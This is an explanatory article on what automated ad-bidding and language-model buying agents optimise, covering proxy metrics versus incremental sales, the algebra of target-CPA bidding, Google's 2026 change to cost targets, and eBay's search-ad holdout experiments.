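# What automated advertising agents should maximise, and which trade-offs they must not make alone

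## How an advertising agent is told what to pursue

Much of the advertising on the internet is sold one display at a time. When someone opens a web page or types a search, an automated auction picks the ad before the page finishes loading. Nobody could price each display by hand, so advertisers use a bidding agent, which is software that turns an advertiser's goal and limits into a separate price for every opportunity. More recently, some advertisers have begun to try buying agents, which are language-model systems that plan, negotiate and adjust whole campaigns.

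Either kind of agent needs a number to pursue. A business wants profitable customers it would not otherwise have had, but no system reports that directly. The usual candidates are sales credited to ads in the records, sales the ads caused, and the attention the ads received. An agent will often buy different ads depending on which of these it pursues.

### From page load to sale

One example is a small online shop that sells walking boots at $100 a pair. When a reader opens an article on a news site, code on the page offers the empty ad slot to an exchange. The exchange sends bidders details of the page, the device, the rough location and sometimes an identifier that links the reader to earlier visits elsewhere. The shop's bidding agent estimates how likely this reader is to buy if the ad appears, and converts the estimate into a bid. All of this has to happen within about 100 milliseconds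 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining agentic AI*). The exchange compares the bids, and the winner's ad loads. In a first-price auction, the design Google adopted for its ad exchange in 2019, the winner pays what it bid.

The reader may then click the ad and buy from the shop's site. Tracking code on the shop's order page reports the purchase to the ad platform, which tries to match it to an earlier display or click. The industry calls the purchase a conversion, a term that covers any action the advertiser wants, such as installing an app or completing a form.

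Search ads follow much the same sequence, with the search itself as the strongest clue. Google's *About Smart Bidding*, the help page for its main family of automated bidding strategies, lists the clues the software uses at each auction, including the device, city, hour, browser, exact words of the query, and whether the person put a product in a shopping cart last week.

An advertising agent receives its data in stages. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), describes an agent that estimates the value of showing an ad before it bids and learns the price only after the auction clears. Clicks come next, and sales may follow days later. The agent never observes what the same reader would have done without the ad.

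### How a sale gets credited to an ad

Suppose a customer scrolls past the shop's banner ad on Monday, watches twelve seconds of its video ad on Wednesday, and on Friday searches for the shop by name, clicks the ad above the results and buys. The attribution rule determines which ad gets credit for the sale.

A last-click rule gives all the credit to Friday's search ad. A view-through rule allows credit for an ad that was shown but not clicked, so if the customer had typed the shop's address on Friday instead, the rule could have credited the banner with the sale. Google applies a stricter version to video in Smart Bidding. Ten seconds of viewing counts as an engagement, and a website conversion within three days of it counts as a result, so Wednesday's video would qualify.

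Modelled attribution replaces the fixed rule with statistics. A model may divide one sale among several ads according to patterns in past customers' paths. Platforms also use models to estimate conversions they cannot observe, for instance because a browser blocks tracking. Both uses produce guesses about credit without testing whether the ads caused the sales.

Cost per action (CPA) is spending divided by the number of conversions credited to ads. Return on ad spend (ROAS) is the revenue credited to ads divided by spending. A target CPA or target ROAS is the average that the advertiser asks the agent to achieve. Both ratios depend on the rule the advertiser picks for crediting ads, so changing the rule can improve either figure without any extra sales.

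### Three targets for one shop

These numbers are invented, but real advertisers face the same kind of arithmetic. In a holdout experiment, the shop splits its market at random into two equal halves and spends $800 showing ads to only one of them. People in that half buy 60 pairs of boots, and the platform credits 40 of those sales to the ads. People in the other half buy 50 pairs.

Judged on performance, meaning attributed conversions or revenue, the campaign looks excellent, with a CPA of $20 and a ROAS of 5. If the shop keeps $30 on each pair after paying for the boots and postage, 40 sales earn it $1,200 before the $800 spent on advertising. But this target counts all 40 sales, even though most of those customers would have bought anyway. It also leaves out sales that the tracking never connects to an ad, such as a purchase six months later.

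Incrementality counts only the conversions that would not have happened without the ads. The halves differ by 10 pairs, so each extra sale cost $80 and the shop lost $500. This measure is much closer to what the owner cares about, but the estimate is poor. With counts as small as 60 and 50, chance alone moves the difference by about 10 in either direction (the square root of 110), and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 30 pairs. A shop this size would need a longer or larger test to know whether its ads work, and even that would miss sales made after it ends.

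Attention metrics estimate how long people look at an ad, or how likely they are to look at it. If the $800 bought 100,000 displays and people looked at each for an average of 1.2 seconds, the shop paid $24 an hour for about 33 hours of viewing. This figure is available quickly and includes people who will remember the boots in autumn, but it doesn't measure whether they want boots.

### Objectives, constraints and proxies

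An objective is the quantity an agent tries to make as large as possible. A constraint is a condition that its choices must meet while it does so. Aggarwal and colleagues write the standard bidding problem roughly like this:

maximise Σ xⱼvⱼ
subject to Σ pⱼ ≤ B and Σ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ · Σ pⱼ

The sums run over all auctions j. xⱼ is 1 if the agent wins auction j and 0 if it loses, vⱼ is the predicted value of winning, and pⱼ is the price paid. B is the budget, and τ is the minimum value per dollar the advertiser will accept. If value is measured in conversions, a target CPA of $20 sets τ at one twentieth of a conversion per dollar. In the simplest auctions, the solution is to bid a constant multiple of the predicted value.

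Cost appears only in the constraints, so an agent with this objective gains nothing by saving money as long as it stays within the budget and the average. Economists more often assume a bidder that maximises Σ(xⱼvⱼ − pⱼ), value minus payment, and the two objectives can easily lead to different purchases. Suppose that 30 of the shop's 40 credited sales cost $15 each and the last ten cost $35 each. The average is exactly $20, so an agent that maximises conversions buys all 40. At $30 of margin per pair, the last ten lose money even if the attribution is correct, because the shop clears $400 with them and $450 without them.

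Google lists target ROAS (return on ad spend) under the business goal "Increase profit". As its own researchers formulate it, target ROAS maximises conversion value subject to a floor on the average return, which coincides with maximising profit only by chance. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, one reason advertisers accept this substitute is that maximising conversion value minus ad spend requires a monetary value for every conversion, which many advertisers would struggle to supply.

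Attributed conversions are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the business wants. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The law covers at least three different failures, which need different fixes.

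Sometimes the proxy was never closely tied to the goal. An agent that seeks probable buyers will find people who put boots in a cart last week, most of whom would have bought them without the ad. This error is present from the first bid, even if nobody cheats and the agent pushes nothing to an extreme. More data of the same kind will not remove it, but a different measurement might.

A proxy can also track the goal well under ordinary conditions but stop tracking it when an agent optimises strongly for it. Boot ads that stay on screen longer may sell more boots on normal news sites. But an agent told to buy on-screen seconds as cheaply as possible will move away from those sites, towards pages that pin a video to the corner of the screen while the visitor reads something else. The correlation between screen time and sales came from pages where the agent no longer buys ads.

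Other people can also fake the number. If the shop pays a marketing partner for every newsletter sign-up, the partner can write a script that fills in the form. The partner will adapt to each new check, so a fix that works in January may be useless by June.

Human buyers can also let good-looking numbers override their judgment. *36% of marketers keep funding channels they think don't work, Funnel finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey with 233 responses in which 36% admitted that they keep paying for channels they believe are failing because the numbers look too good. Funnel sells marketing-data software and has an interest in that finding, but marketers have little obvious reason to admit this if it isn't true.

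### Bidding agents and buying agents

A bidding agent receives its goal as a few settings, while a buying agent receives a brief in ordinary language. The buying agent breaks the brief into steps and calls other software to check what ad space is available, negotiate a price, set up the deal and report on delivery. The 100-millisecond limit leaves little time for a language model to run inside the auction, so a buying agent will often give instructions to a bidding agent.

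Scott Ensign, chief strategy officer of the independent American media agency Butler/Till, described an early example at an industry summit in May 2026. The agency's instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, negotiated with a seller agent run by the ad-technology company PubMatic. In a second purchase, directly from Yahoo, the system returned five ranked packages almost at once, while a human salesperson might have taken days.

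Digiday (2026) describes a game at the same summit that shows how loose a written brief can be. Each team had $6,000 and had to win the most impressions (single displays of an ad) at the lowest price, by instructing a buying agent that bargained with a seller agent over space on Netflix. The floor price was $30 per thousand impressions. The winning team first asked for a price under $30, a high completion rate, a particular audience, efficient reach and "added value". After a refusal, the team itself offered $35. It got 171,428 impressions, while the same money would have bought 200,000 at the floor price. A conference game is weak evidence, but this brief did not tell the agent which aim to give up first.

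Glenniss Richards of Bayer described how optimising software favoured the data providers with the most evidence of past returns, so the new partners her team wanted to test received no spending. Using past returns as the proxy left out what the company would learn from trying someone new.

The two kinds of agent are at different stages of use. Google's Performance Max, a campaign type in which software chooses bids and placements, accounted for 62% of spending on Google Shopping ads in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to a report covered by Search Engine Land. Andrew Lolk, who runs an agency for such campaigns, said in Search Engine Journal's *Optmyzr Report Finds Google Ads Engagement Rising While Efficiency Holds* that every account now runs Smart Bidding, which is either an exaggeration or close to the truth.

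Buying agents handle far less money. The agency Butler/Till claims to have made the first such purchase, but in August 2026 Ensign put the agents' share of its spending in the low single digits and declined to give exact figures, according to Digiday's *Why agentic media buying is becoming a client-by-client configuration job*. Surveys can make adoption look wider because they count firms rather than dollars. Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* reports that when the trade body IAB Europe asked 29 respondents how they use AI in advertising, 38%, or about 11 people, selected agentic buying and selling. Of the 47 who answered a question on autonomy, 36 had either no agent in everyday use or one that people direct or plan alongside. Most agents now in use either make recommendations or wait for approval.

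### Which target advertisers choose

The best recent evidence on targets is *The Paradox of Plenty* (2026) by CIMM, an American coalition of media and advertising companies that works on measurement. CIMM asked 197 experienced marketers at companies with US marketing budgets above $50 million to name the most important kind of measurement.

| Kind of measurement | Share naming it most important |
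|---|---|
| Media performance (CPA, ROAS, sales lift) | 39% |
| Attribution | 20% |
| Brand impact | 17% |
| Audience delivery | 13% |
| Media delivery | 8% |
| Attention | 3% |
| Verification (fraud, viewability) | 2% |

Performance ranks first and attention ranks very low. The respondents also trusted attention metrics least, rating them 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.5 for performance. One executive at a packaged-goods company had compared attention scores with viewability, which measures only whether an ad had the chance to be seen. The executive found the two so similar that the company paused its adoption of attention metrics.

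The survey doesn't show how many advertisers pursue sales caused by their ads. CIMM counts sales lift, which can be an incremental measure, as a performance measure along with CPA and ROAS, so the 39% combines two of the three targets. The questions were also about measuring television and video, not the goals set in bidding systems. Comscore (2026) came somewhat closer to measuring those goals. In its poll of more than 200 buyers of automated advertising, 62% ranked conversion rate among the most important measures of a campaign, and 47% did so for ROAS.

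Incrementality ranks much higher when surveys ask which methods advertisers use at all. In IAB's *State of Data 2026* (2026), a survey of 430 American buyers, 76% ran incrementality tests, slightly more than the 73% who used attribution. Among the 103 senior marketers in MMA Global (2026), 51% ran them, while 68% relied on platform metrics and simple A/B tests. Wording probably explains part of the gap between the two surveys, since the IAB figure includes tests that ad platforms build into their own products.

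Incrementality tests are too infrequent to guide each bid directly. IAB's respondents typically ran three to five a year, while a bidding agent needs a value for every auction. Attributed conversions arrive continuously and in a format the agent can use. All four of Google's Smart Bidding strategies pursue conversions or conversion value, so an advertiser who uses one of them has chosen performance, whatever the incrementality tests find.

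## Google's 2026 change to cost targets: a ceiling or a goal

If an advertiser sets a daily budget of $50 and a target CPA of $10, and the bidding agent finds ten conversions at $5 each, the agent can spend the whole budget at half the target CPA. Google's software often produced results like this until August 2026, when Google changed it so that the average CPA of campaigns limited by their budgets would be closer to the target. Advertisers argued for weeks about whether the change fixed a problem or left them worse off. The answer depends largely on whether a target CPA is the highest average cost the advertiser will accept or the average cost the advertiser wants.

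### How two limits become one bid

The standard bidding problem treats the target as a ceiling. The symbols are the same as before, except that vⱼ now counts expected conversions (usually a small fraction, such as 0.02) and a target cost T, in dollars per conversion, replaces the minimum return τ:

maximise Σ xⱼvⱼ
subject to Σ xⱼpⱼ ≤ B and Σ xⱼpⱼ ≤ T · Σ xⱼvⱼ

To solve the problem, attach a price to each limit. The price of the budget, μ, is the number of extra conversions that one more dollar of budget would bring. The price of the target, λ, is the number that one more dollar of room under the target would bring. If a limit isn't binding, its price is zero, because loosening it would change nothing. Adding the priced limits to the objective gives:

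Σ xⱼvⱼ + μ(B − Σ xⱼpⱼ) + λ(T · Σ xⱼvⱼ − Σ xⱼpⱼ)

The terms that involve a single auction are:

xⱼ · [vⱼ(1 + λT) − pⱼ(λ + μ)]

The agent should buy when the bracket is positive, which means whenever the price is below:

bⱼ = vⱼ(1 + λT) / (λ + μ)

In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the agent can bid bⱼ and win exactly the auctions worth winning. In a first-price auction, bⱼ is the most the agent should pay, but the best bid is lower.

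Nobody knows λ and μ in advance. Aggarwal and colleagues describe agents that estimate them from past auctions and correct them continually. When spending runs ahead of the budget, for instance, the agent raises μ, which lowers its bids.

Suppose first that only the budget binds. Then λ is zero, the bid is vⱼ/μ, and T has disappeared from the formula. The agent buys the cheapest conversions it can find until the money runs out, and the average cost ends up somewhere below the target. Frederick Vallaeys, in *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient*, compares this to sending a colleague out for snacks with $100 and an instruction to average no more than $2 each. The colleague finds an aisle of $1 snacks and comes back with a hundred of them. (Vallaeys calls the τ in the survey's bid formula the required return, but the algebra only works if it is the allowed cost, written T here.)

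If only the target binds, μ is zero and the bid becomes vⱼ(T + 1/λ), so the agent offers more than T for each expected conversion. Cheap conversions pull the average cost below the target, which lets the agent buy more expensive ones until the average rises to T. A campaign that exactly meets a $10 target has therefore usually paid more than $10 for its last conversions.

### What the last conversions cost

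Suppose an agent can buy ten conversions at $5 each and ten at $15 each. The target CPA is $10, and each conversion earns the business $12 before the cost of the ad. With plenty of budget, the agent buys all twenty for $200. The average cost is $10, which meets the target, and the business makes $40 ($240 − $200). If the agent had stopped after the ten $5 conversions, it would have spent $50 and the business would have made $70.

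Each $15 conversion uses up $5 of room under the target, so each dollar of room allows a fifth of a conversion. λ is therefore 0.2, and the bid formula, T + 1/λ, gives $15. The agent is following its instructions correctly, even though it offers $15 for a sale worth $12.

An agent that maximises profit would bid $12 per expected conversion and buy only the ten cheap conversions. If its budget were too small for that, it would scale down all its bids by the same factor. Aggarwal and colleagues express both objectives as the value won minus a weighted share of the payments. The weight ranges from 0, for an agent that maximises value, to 1, for an agent that maximises profit.

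Setting the target at the $12 break-even point doesn't make the first agent behave like the second, because it lets the first agent buy even more expensive conversions. The right target is below $12, and how far below depends on which other conversions are available and what they cost. An advertiser can roughly estimate this by comparing results at two levels of spending. Raising spending from $50 to $200 brought ten more conversions for $150, or $15 each, even though the average across all conversions was $10.

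A target ROAS has the same weakness, and it also depends on the margin. *Your Google Ads Account Is Hitting Its Targets* (Stemen, 2026) lists outdated profit margins among the reasons a business may fail to grow even when its campaigns meet their targets. At a ROAS of 4, a shop with a 20% margin earns 80 cents before ad costs for every dollar it spends on ads, so it loses money, while a shop with a 60% margin earns $2.40. These calculations assume that the ads caused the sales, which eBay's search advertising experiments give reason to doubt.

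With a budget of only $50, an agent that buys the cheapest conversions first gets ten. An agent that steers to a $10 average gets five, or in expectation two and a half of each kind. Once total spending and average cost are both fixed, the number of conversions follows by division and there is nothing left to maximise. At larger budgets the gap narrows:

| Budget | Conversions, cheapest first | Average cost | Profit | Conversions, steered to $10 | Profit |
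|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 | $5.00 | $70 | 5 | $10 |
| $100 | 13.3 | $7.50 | $60 | 10 | $20 |
| $200 | 20 | $10.00 | $40 | 20 | $40 |

Steering to the target makes planning easier, because doubling the budget doubles the conversions. But it also makes every budget increase look profitable, even though no budget in the steered column earns as much as the first $50 did when the agent bought the cheapest conversions first. When the agent buys that way, the average cost per conversion climbs from $5 to $7.50, which warns the advertiser that the extra conversions are expensive.

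In the $50 row, an agent that has a tight budget and buys the cheapest conversions first gets the same ten conversions that a profit maximiser would choose. Advertisers who paired a loose target with a small, well-chosen budget were therefore getting close to the maximum profit, even though the agent doesn't aim for it.

### What Google changed

Google announced the change on 15 June 2026 and rolled it out worldwide between 17 and 27 August, according to the notice quoted in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (Schwartz, 2026). It applies to Search, Shopping, Performance Max, Demand Gen and Travel campaigns that use a target CPA or target ROAS and that Google labels "Limited by budget". Hotel and Display campaigns already worked this way, and app campaigns kept the old behaviour.

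Google's help page *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a $10 target CPA that has recently been delivering conversions at $5. After the change, the campaign "will deliver more closely to a $10 actual CPA". An advertiser who wants to stay at $5 has to lower the target to $5, or can set it to $7 if the business can afford that. Advertisers were also given the option of raising the budget or moving to a strategy without a target. From 6 July, a Bid Target Adjustment Tool compared past results with the current setting and let the advertiser apply a new target.

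Google did not edit anyone's target or budget, but an advertiser who did nothing would still get different purchases from the same settings. Google could have preserved the purchases by moving each target to match recent results, but that would have overwritten numbers that some advertisers had chosen deliberately.

In June, Google renamed "Maximize conversions with a Target CPA" to "Target CPA" and changed the ROAS label in the same way. Google (2026) told developers that this affected only the labels, not bids. But in the same notice, it wrote that target-based campaigns pursue the stated target "rather than maximizing volume by internally lowering bids" when budgets are tight. That fairly describes the August change, which understandably led to some confusion between the two.

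### Why Google wanted it

Google says the change is meant to make results more predictable. Its *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* calls the old behaviour confusing because a campaign that was beating its target could give unpredictable results once the advertiser raised the budget. Ginny Marvin, who speaks for Google Ads to advertisers, said that campaigns with enough budget already performed close to their targets, and that the update would make targets work the same way whether or not a campaign had enough budget. "The target will more precisely control your ROI," she wrote, in a reply reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Making Broader Smart Bidding Updates?* (2026).

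Aaron Levy, whose comments Search Engine Journal reported, illustrated a real difficulty with a campaign that had a target CPA of $12 and an actual CPA of $8. If the advertiser doubled the budget, the CPA might jump to $16. Taken literally, this means the extra money bought no extra conversions, since doubling both the spending and the cost per conversion leaves the number of conversions unchanged. It also breaks the $12 ceiling, which an agent solving the problem above would not do. So some of what Google set out to fix may have been poor control of bids, which is a separate fault from beating the target.

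Even with better control, growth would be expensive. Suppose the campaign gets 100 conversions for $800, or $8 each. If it spends $1,600 at an average of $12, it gets about 133, so the additional 33 cost about $24 each. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce (smec), which manages Google Ads for retailers, had seen Google slides in which spending rose fivefold at a constant return. He did not find them credible, because returns diminish as spending grows.

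Ryan still thought Google had a case. In *Google's Smart Bidding Change*, a podcast episode recorded with Scharmüller in July, he described data from thousands of campaigns. As campaigns collected more conversions each month, the share that missed their ROAS targets fell almost to zero, but the share that beat them stayed between 20% and 25%. Ryan read this as evidence that the software was too conservative and passed up sales that advertisers had said they were willing to pay for. The figure covers more than budget-limited campaigns, so we can't tell from it how much of the surplus came from tight budgets.

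### What advertisers stood to lose

Joey Bidner wrote that several of his best accounts deliberately ran with loose targets, according to Search Engine Journal. He wanted a gap between target and result so that the software had room to look for efficient traffic while the budget limited spending. Kirk Williams asked whether Google was building a system that would "literally choose to be dumber" when money was short.

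ROAS is the value of an average click divided by its price, so with spending fixed, the return can fall only if clicks are worth less or cost more. Christian Scharmüller, Ryan's co-host, made this point before the rollout and guessed that Google would prefer more expensive clicks. Google has not published the mechanism, but Marvin's remark that bidding will be the same with or without a tight budget suggests that the agent may bid as if money were plentiful and stop when the budget is gone. In the worked example, that would buy a quarter of the twenty conversions for $50, half of them at $15.

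When another advertiser asked whether campaigns would end up with lower-quality traffic, Marvin answered that the system looks for as many conversions as possible at the chosen target. Her answer describes the new rule accurately but doesn't address the objection, because a campaign that spends $50 at an average of $10 gets five conversions when ten were available.

Jyll Saskin Gales, who coaches advertisers on Google Ads, thought the dispute had an easy remedy, which was for anyone happy with the $5 conversions they were getting to set the target to $5. This is right in the worked example, where a $5 target with a $50 budget buys the ten cheap conversions. It works less well when prices change. If the cheap conversions rise to $6, a $5 target rules out all of them, while the old combination of a $10 ceiling and a $50 budget would have bought eight. The advertiser has to keep updating the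 target, which wasn't necessary with the old ceiling.

Some advertisers had also adjusted their targets using records other than Google's. Ryan described a client that relied on its own Adobe data, which showed it only breaking even when Google reported a return above the target. If the return fell to the target, the client would lose money, but Google's reports would not show the loss. This client could raise its target too, but it would have to work out again which figure in Google's reports matches its own accounts.

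For advertisers with a fixed budget, Google recommends Maximize conversions or Maximize conversion value, which spend the full budget without a target. In the worked example, Maximize conversions buys the ten cheap conversions for $50, just as the old arrangement did. But on a day when only the $15 conversions are available, it spends the $50 on those and loses $3 on each, whereas a $10 ceiling would have left the money unspent. Google acknowledges that CPA and ROAS will fluctuate under these strategies. Advertisers lost a way to set both a spending limit and an average-cost limit and have the software do as well as it could within them.

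Vallaeys calls this "dual control" and suggests rebuilding it outside Google, with rules that adjust targets and budgets based on business results. His company, Optmyzr, sells software for that purpose, but the gap he describes is real.

Google runs the bidding agent and also sells the ads. Marvin said repeatedly that the change would not raise spending on a campaign that was already short of budget, and for any single campaign that is true. But if the same $50 buys five conversions where it once bought ten, Google can sell the clicks it no longer buys to other advertisers. Google's revenue could then rise without any advertiser increasing a budget. This does not show that revenue was the motive, and other advertisers may benefit from the extra clicks.

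### What happened to prices and returns

Ryan posted the first data on 14 September, about two and a half weeks after the rollout ended. His chart, reproduced in Schwartz's (2026) *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update*, compares the median price of a click in budget-limited campaigns with that in other campaigns. Prices were rising for the budget-limited group, and Ryan said that many cheap clicks had become available to everyone else. A second chart suggested that the budget-limited campaigns had been losing auctions because of low bids and that this was reversing. Both charts fit Scharmüller's guess that the return would fall mainly because clicks became more expensive.

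*Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) gave fuller figures in October. The median budget-limited campaign in smec's data had been beating its ROAS target by about 20% and was roughly on target within three weeks. If the target stayed the same, the same budget would bring in about a sixth less credited revenue. At one British homeware retailer, the price of a click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week, so a fixed budget would buy 37% fewer clicks. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Bidding Changes*, Google had told advertisers to expect a brief calibration period with minor fluctuations. Ryan and Scharmüller concluded that Google had diagnosed the problem correctly and had done what it promised, but much faster than its talk of a smooth adjustment implied.

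These numbers are good evidence that the change took effect, but weaker evidence of what it cost advertisers. They come from the campaigns of one company that works mostly with retailers. The gap between return and target also closes when an advertiser raises the target, as Google had been urging advertisers to do. ROAS counts credited revenue rather than profit, so profit may have fallen by more or less than ROAS did.

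Vallaeys had suggested using campaigns with ample budgets as an imperfect control group, since Google said their bidding would not change. But if those campaigns picked up the cheap clicks that budget-limited campaigns had given up, their own prices would fall, and the difference between the groups would overstate how much prices rose for the budget-limited ones. Ryan and Scharmüller also believe that some advertisers whose campaigns were not affected raised their ROAS targets anyway, which would make the comparison less reliable.

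On 1 September, Google also began converting some search campaigns to AI Max, which can show ads on a wider range of searches, and it planned to remove a language setting later that month. PPC Land's *Google today forces overperforming CPAs up across 5 campaign types* (2026) warned that any movement in September would have several possible explanations. That applies less to the homeware retailer's sudden jump than to slower changes, but one week of results from one retailer is still weak evidence.

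Other platforms are replacing ceilings with averages more openly. OpenAI set 9 November 2026 as the date when new conversion campaigns on ChatGPT get a target CPA instead of a maximum bid, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets*. From 18 November, if outside software creates a campaign through OpenAI's API and sends a maximum bid in the old field, OpenAI's system will treat the number as an average. A buying agent that has not been updated could therefore send $10 as its maximum bid and pay $14 for some conversions.

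### Smart Bidding Exploration: a tolerance in writing

Smart Bidding Exploration, another Google feature, introduced in 2025, also lets an agent accept a lower return, but the advertiser decides how much lower by setting a tolerance on its target ROAS. If the target is 4 and the tolerance is 10%, the agent may accept a return as low as 3.6. It uses this tolerance to bid on searches that look plausible but have little or no record of producing sales.

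Advertisers have a sound reason to want this, as Bayer's trouble with its untested data partners showed. Trying an unproven search costs money now but may reveal a profitable group of customers. The tolerance caps how much the advertiser will give up to find out. A penalty for missing the target, like the one in Alibaba's bidding benchmark, discourages misses but doesn't limit their size.

In June 2026 Google extended the feature from Search to Performance Max campaigns that have no product feed, and began testing it for Shopping ads. A related feature, promotion mode, lets advertisers schedule a temporary tolerance and extra budget for a sale or product launch. Exploration requires a budget that doesn't limit spending, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Target Changes Don't Reset Learning*, so it doesn't replace what budget-limited advertisers lost in August.

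The published results come from Google's internal data for 11 March to 11 April 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports that campaigns using the feature averaged 19% more conversions and 18% more search categories with at least one conversion. Neither figure shows how return changed. A campaign that accepts a lower return should win more auctions and get more conversions even if it explores nothing new. To show that exploration helps, Google would need to compare these campaigns with others that lowered their ROAS target by the same amount without using the feature. The increase in search categories is some evidence that the agent bought different traffic, but it doesn't show that the traffic was worth the money.

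A small tolerance on return can also allow a large drop in profit. If a shop with a 30% margin spends $10,000 on ads at a ROAS of 4, it gets $40,000 in credited revenue, keeps $12,000 of it and has $2,000 left after paying for the ads. At a ROAS of 3.6, it gets $36,000, keeps $10,800 and has $800 left. By accepting a 10% tolerance on ROAS, the shop has agreed to risk 60% of its profit.

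## eBay's search advertising experiments: recorded sales and caused sales

When someone searches for "ebay", the results may show an ad, which eBay pays for if the person clicks it, just above a free link to eBay. If the person clicks the ad and buys something, a last-click rule credits the ad with the sale, but anyone who searches for eBay by name was probably going there anyway. Economists working with eBay's research lab measured how much this matters by turning the ads off. Their paper, *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015), found that the returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates.

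### Turning off the brand name

eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name on MSN, Microsoft's search service, but kept buying them on Google. Clicks from MSN to eBay, paid and free together, fell by 5.6%. Much of that was seasonal, as the Google traffic showed. After allowing for the season, the loss was about 0.5%, according to the authors' *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"* (2015). Nearly everyone who would have clicked the ad had clicked the free link instead.

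The 99.5% figure is a share of all clicks, not of the paid clicks that eBay gave up. If half the clicks had been paid, about 99% of those would have come back. The 99.5% estimate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the true loss could be 3% or 4% of the traffic.

In January 2013 eBay ran a cleaner test in Germany, turning off its brand ads in a random 8 of the 16 states. Sales in the states that kept the ads fell 0.1% relative to sales in the other states. With only 16 states, the test could have missed an effect of up to about 2% in either direction. Blake and colleagues conclude that brand ads had no measurable or meaningful short-run return. The claim of no measurable return is fair, but the claim of no meaningful return relies more on the MSN result, because the German test could not have detected a 1% rise in sales, which might still have paid for the ads.

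### The regional test

An ad on a non-brand search, such as "used guitar", could plausibly bring in a new customer, because the person searching may not have eBay in mind. To test this, eBay turned off its ads on non-brand searches in 68 of the 210 media markets into which advertisers divide the United States.

The researchers picked 133 markets at random as candidates, then drew pairs of groups from them until they had two with similar sales histories. A coin flip decided which group lost its ads. The analysis compares the change in sales in those 68 markets with the change everywhere else:

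ln(Salesᵢₜ) = β · AdsOnᵢₜ + δₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here i is the market and t is the day. The term γᵢ accounts for permanent differences between markets, δₜ accounts for anything that affects the whole country on a given day, and εᵢₜ is noise. The coefficient β is approximately the percentage by which the ads raised sales. The estimate is 0.66%, with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

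A small effect could still be profitable if the ads were cheap enough. The authors convert β into a return on investment (ROI), where R is revenue and S is spending in the markets that kept their ads:

ROI ≈ β/(1 + β) · R/S − 1

The estimated return on the ad spending is −63%, so each dollar of advertising brought in about 37 cents of revenue. Working backwards, this implies that revenue was about 57 times the ad spending, and that the ads would have had to raise sales by 1.8% to pay for themselves. The top of the 95% confidence interval for β is 1.74%, so the test narrowly rules out breaking even. Doing the calculation in dollars instead of logarithms gives a return of −80%.

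By contrast, a standard regression of eBay's sales on its ad spending put the return above 4,000%, and still above 1,600% after adjusting for market and date. Spending on search ads rises when more people search and click, and people search more when they want to buy. Sales and spending would therefore rise together even if the ads did nothing.

The ads' effect depended on whether the person already knew that eBay was worth checking. Blake and colleagues report that the ads increased purchases by new and infrequent users, but most of the ad spending went on frequent users, whose purchases did not change. They found no consistent pattern across 378 product categories, and fewer than 5% of the category results were statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

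### How an agent ends up with the people who would buy anyway

A bidding agent that optimises for attributed conversions will produce the same result as at eBay, without anyone making a foolish decision. Suppose the boot shop can show ads to either of two groups of 1,000 people, for $400 per group, and the platform credits the ad with every purchase by someone who saw it. The shop still keeps $30 a pair before advertising.

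| | Left boots in a cart last week | Reads about hiking |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers without the ad | 100 | 10 |
| Buyers with the ad (all credited) | 110 | 30 |
| Sales the ad caused | 10 | 20 |
| Cost per credited sale | $3.64 | $13.33 |
| Cost per caused sale | $40 | $20 |
| Profit from the ads | −$100 | $200 |

With $400 to spend, an agent that maximises credited sales chooses the cart group and reports 110 sales instead of 30. The shop loses $100 instead of making $200. In an auction, the agent bids in proportion to the predicted conversion rate, so it bids almost four times as much for a person in the cart group, even though the ad has half the effect on that group.

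Better prediction makes this worse, because the more accurately the agent identifies people who are about to buy, the more it will pay to reach them. Its predictions will keep turning out to be correct, and its data can't show that 100 of the 110 buyers would have bought without the ad. This differs from fraud, where somebody fabricates the clicks, because all 110 buyers are real.

### How large a test has to be

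A holdout experiment supplies the missing comparison. According to Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data*, such a test ignores the attribution settings and counts every conversion in both groups. The effect of an ad is still hard to measure because it is small, while purchases vary enormously from person to person.

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, worked out what this means for a typical large retailer, using median figures from experiments on Yahoo. The campaign costs $0.14 per person and the retailer keeps half of each sale. To earn a 25% return, the ads must bring in $0.175 of gross profit per person, or $0.35 of sales. The average person spends $7 during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot.

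With N people in each group, the expected t-statistic (the effect divided by its standard error) is:

t = √(N/2) · (0.35/75)

With one million people per group, t is 3.3, and the test has about a 95% chance of detecting that the ads had an effect. With 100,000 per group, t is 1.04, and the test will miss the effect of this healthy campaign about three times in four.

Even with the larger test, the retailer can't tell whether to run the campaign again. The campaign breaks even at $0.28 of extra sales per person, and a 25% return takes only $0.07 more. That difference is a fifth of the earlier effect. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the retailer would need 25 times as many people, or 25 million in each group, to detect it with the same confidence.

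The 25 real experiments support this. They involved $2.8 million of spending, and most reached millions of customers. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), still reports a median confidence interval for the return on investment that is over 100 percentage points wide. In the draft, only three experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from zero, and none could do so for a 10% return.

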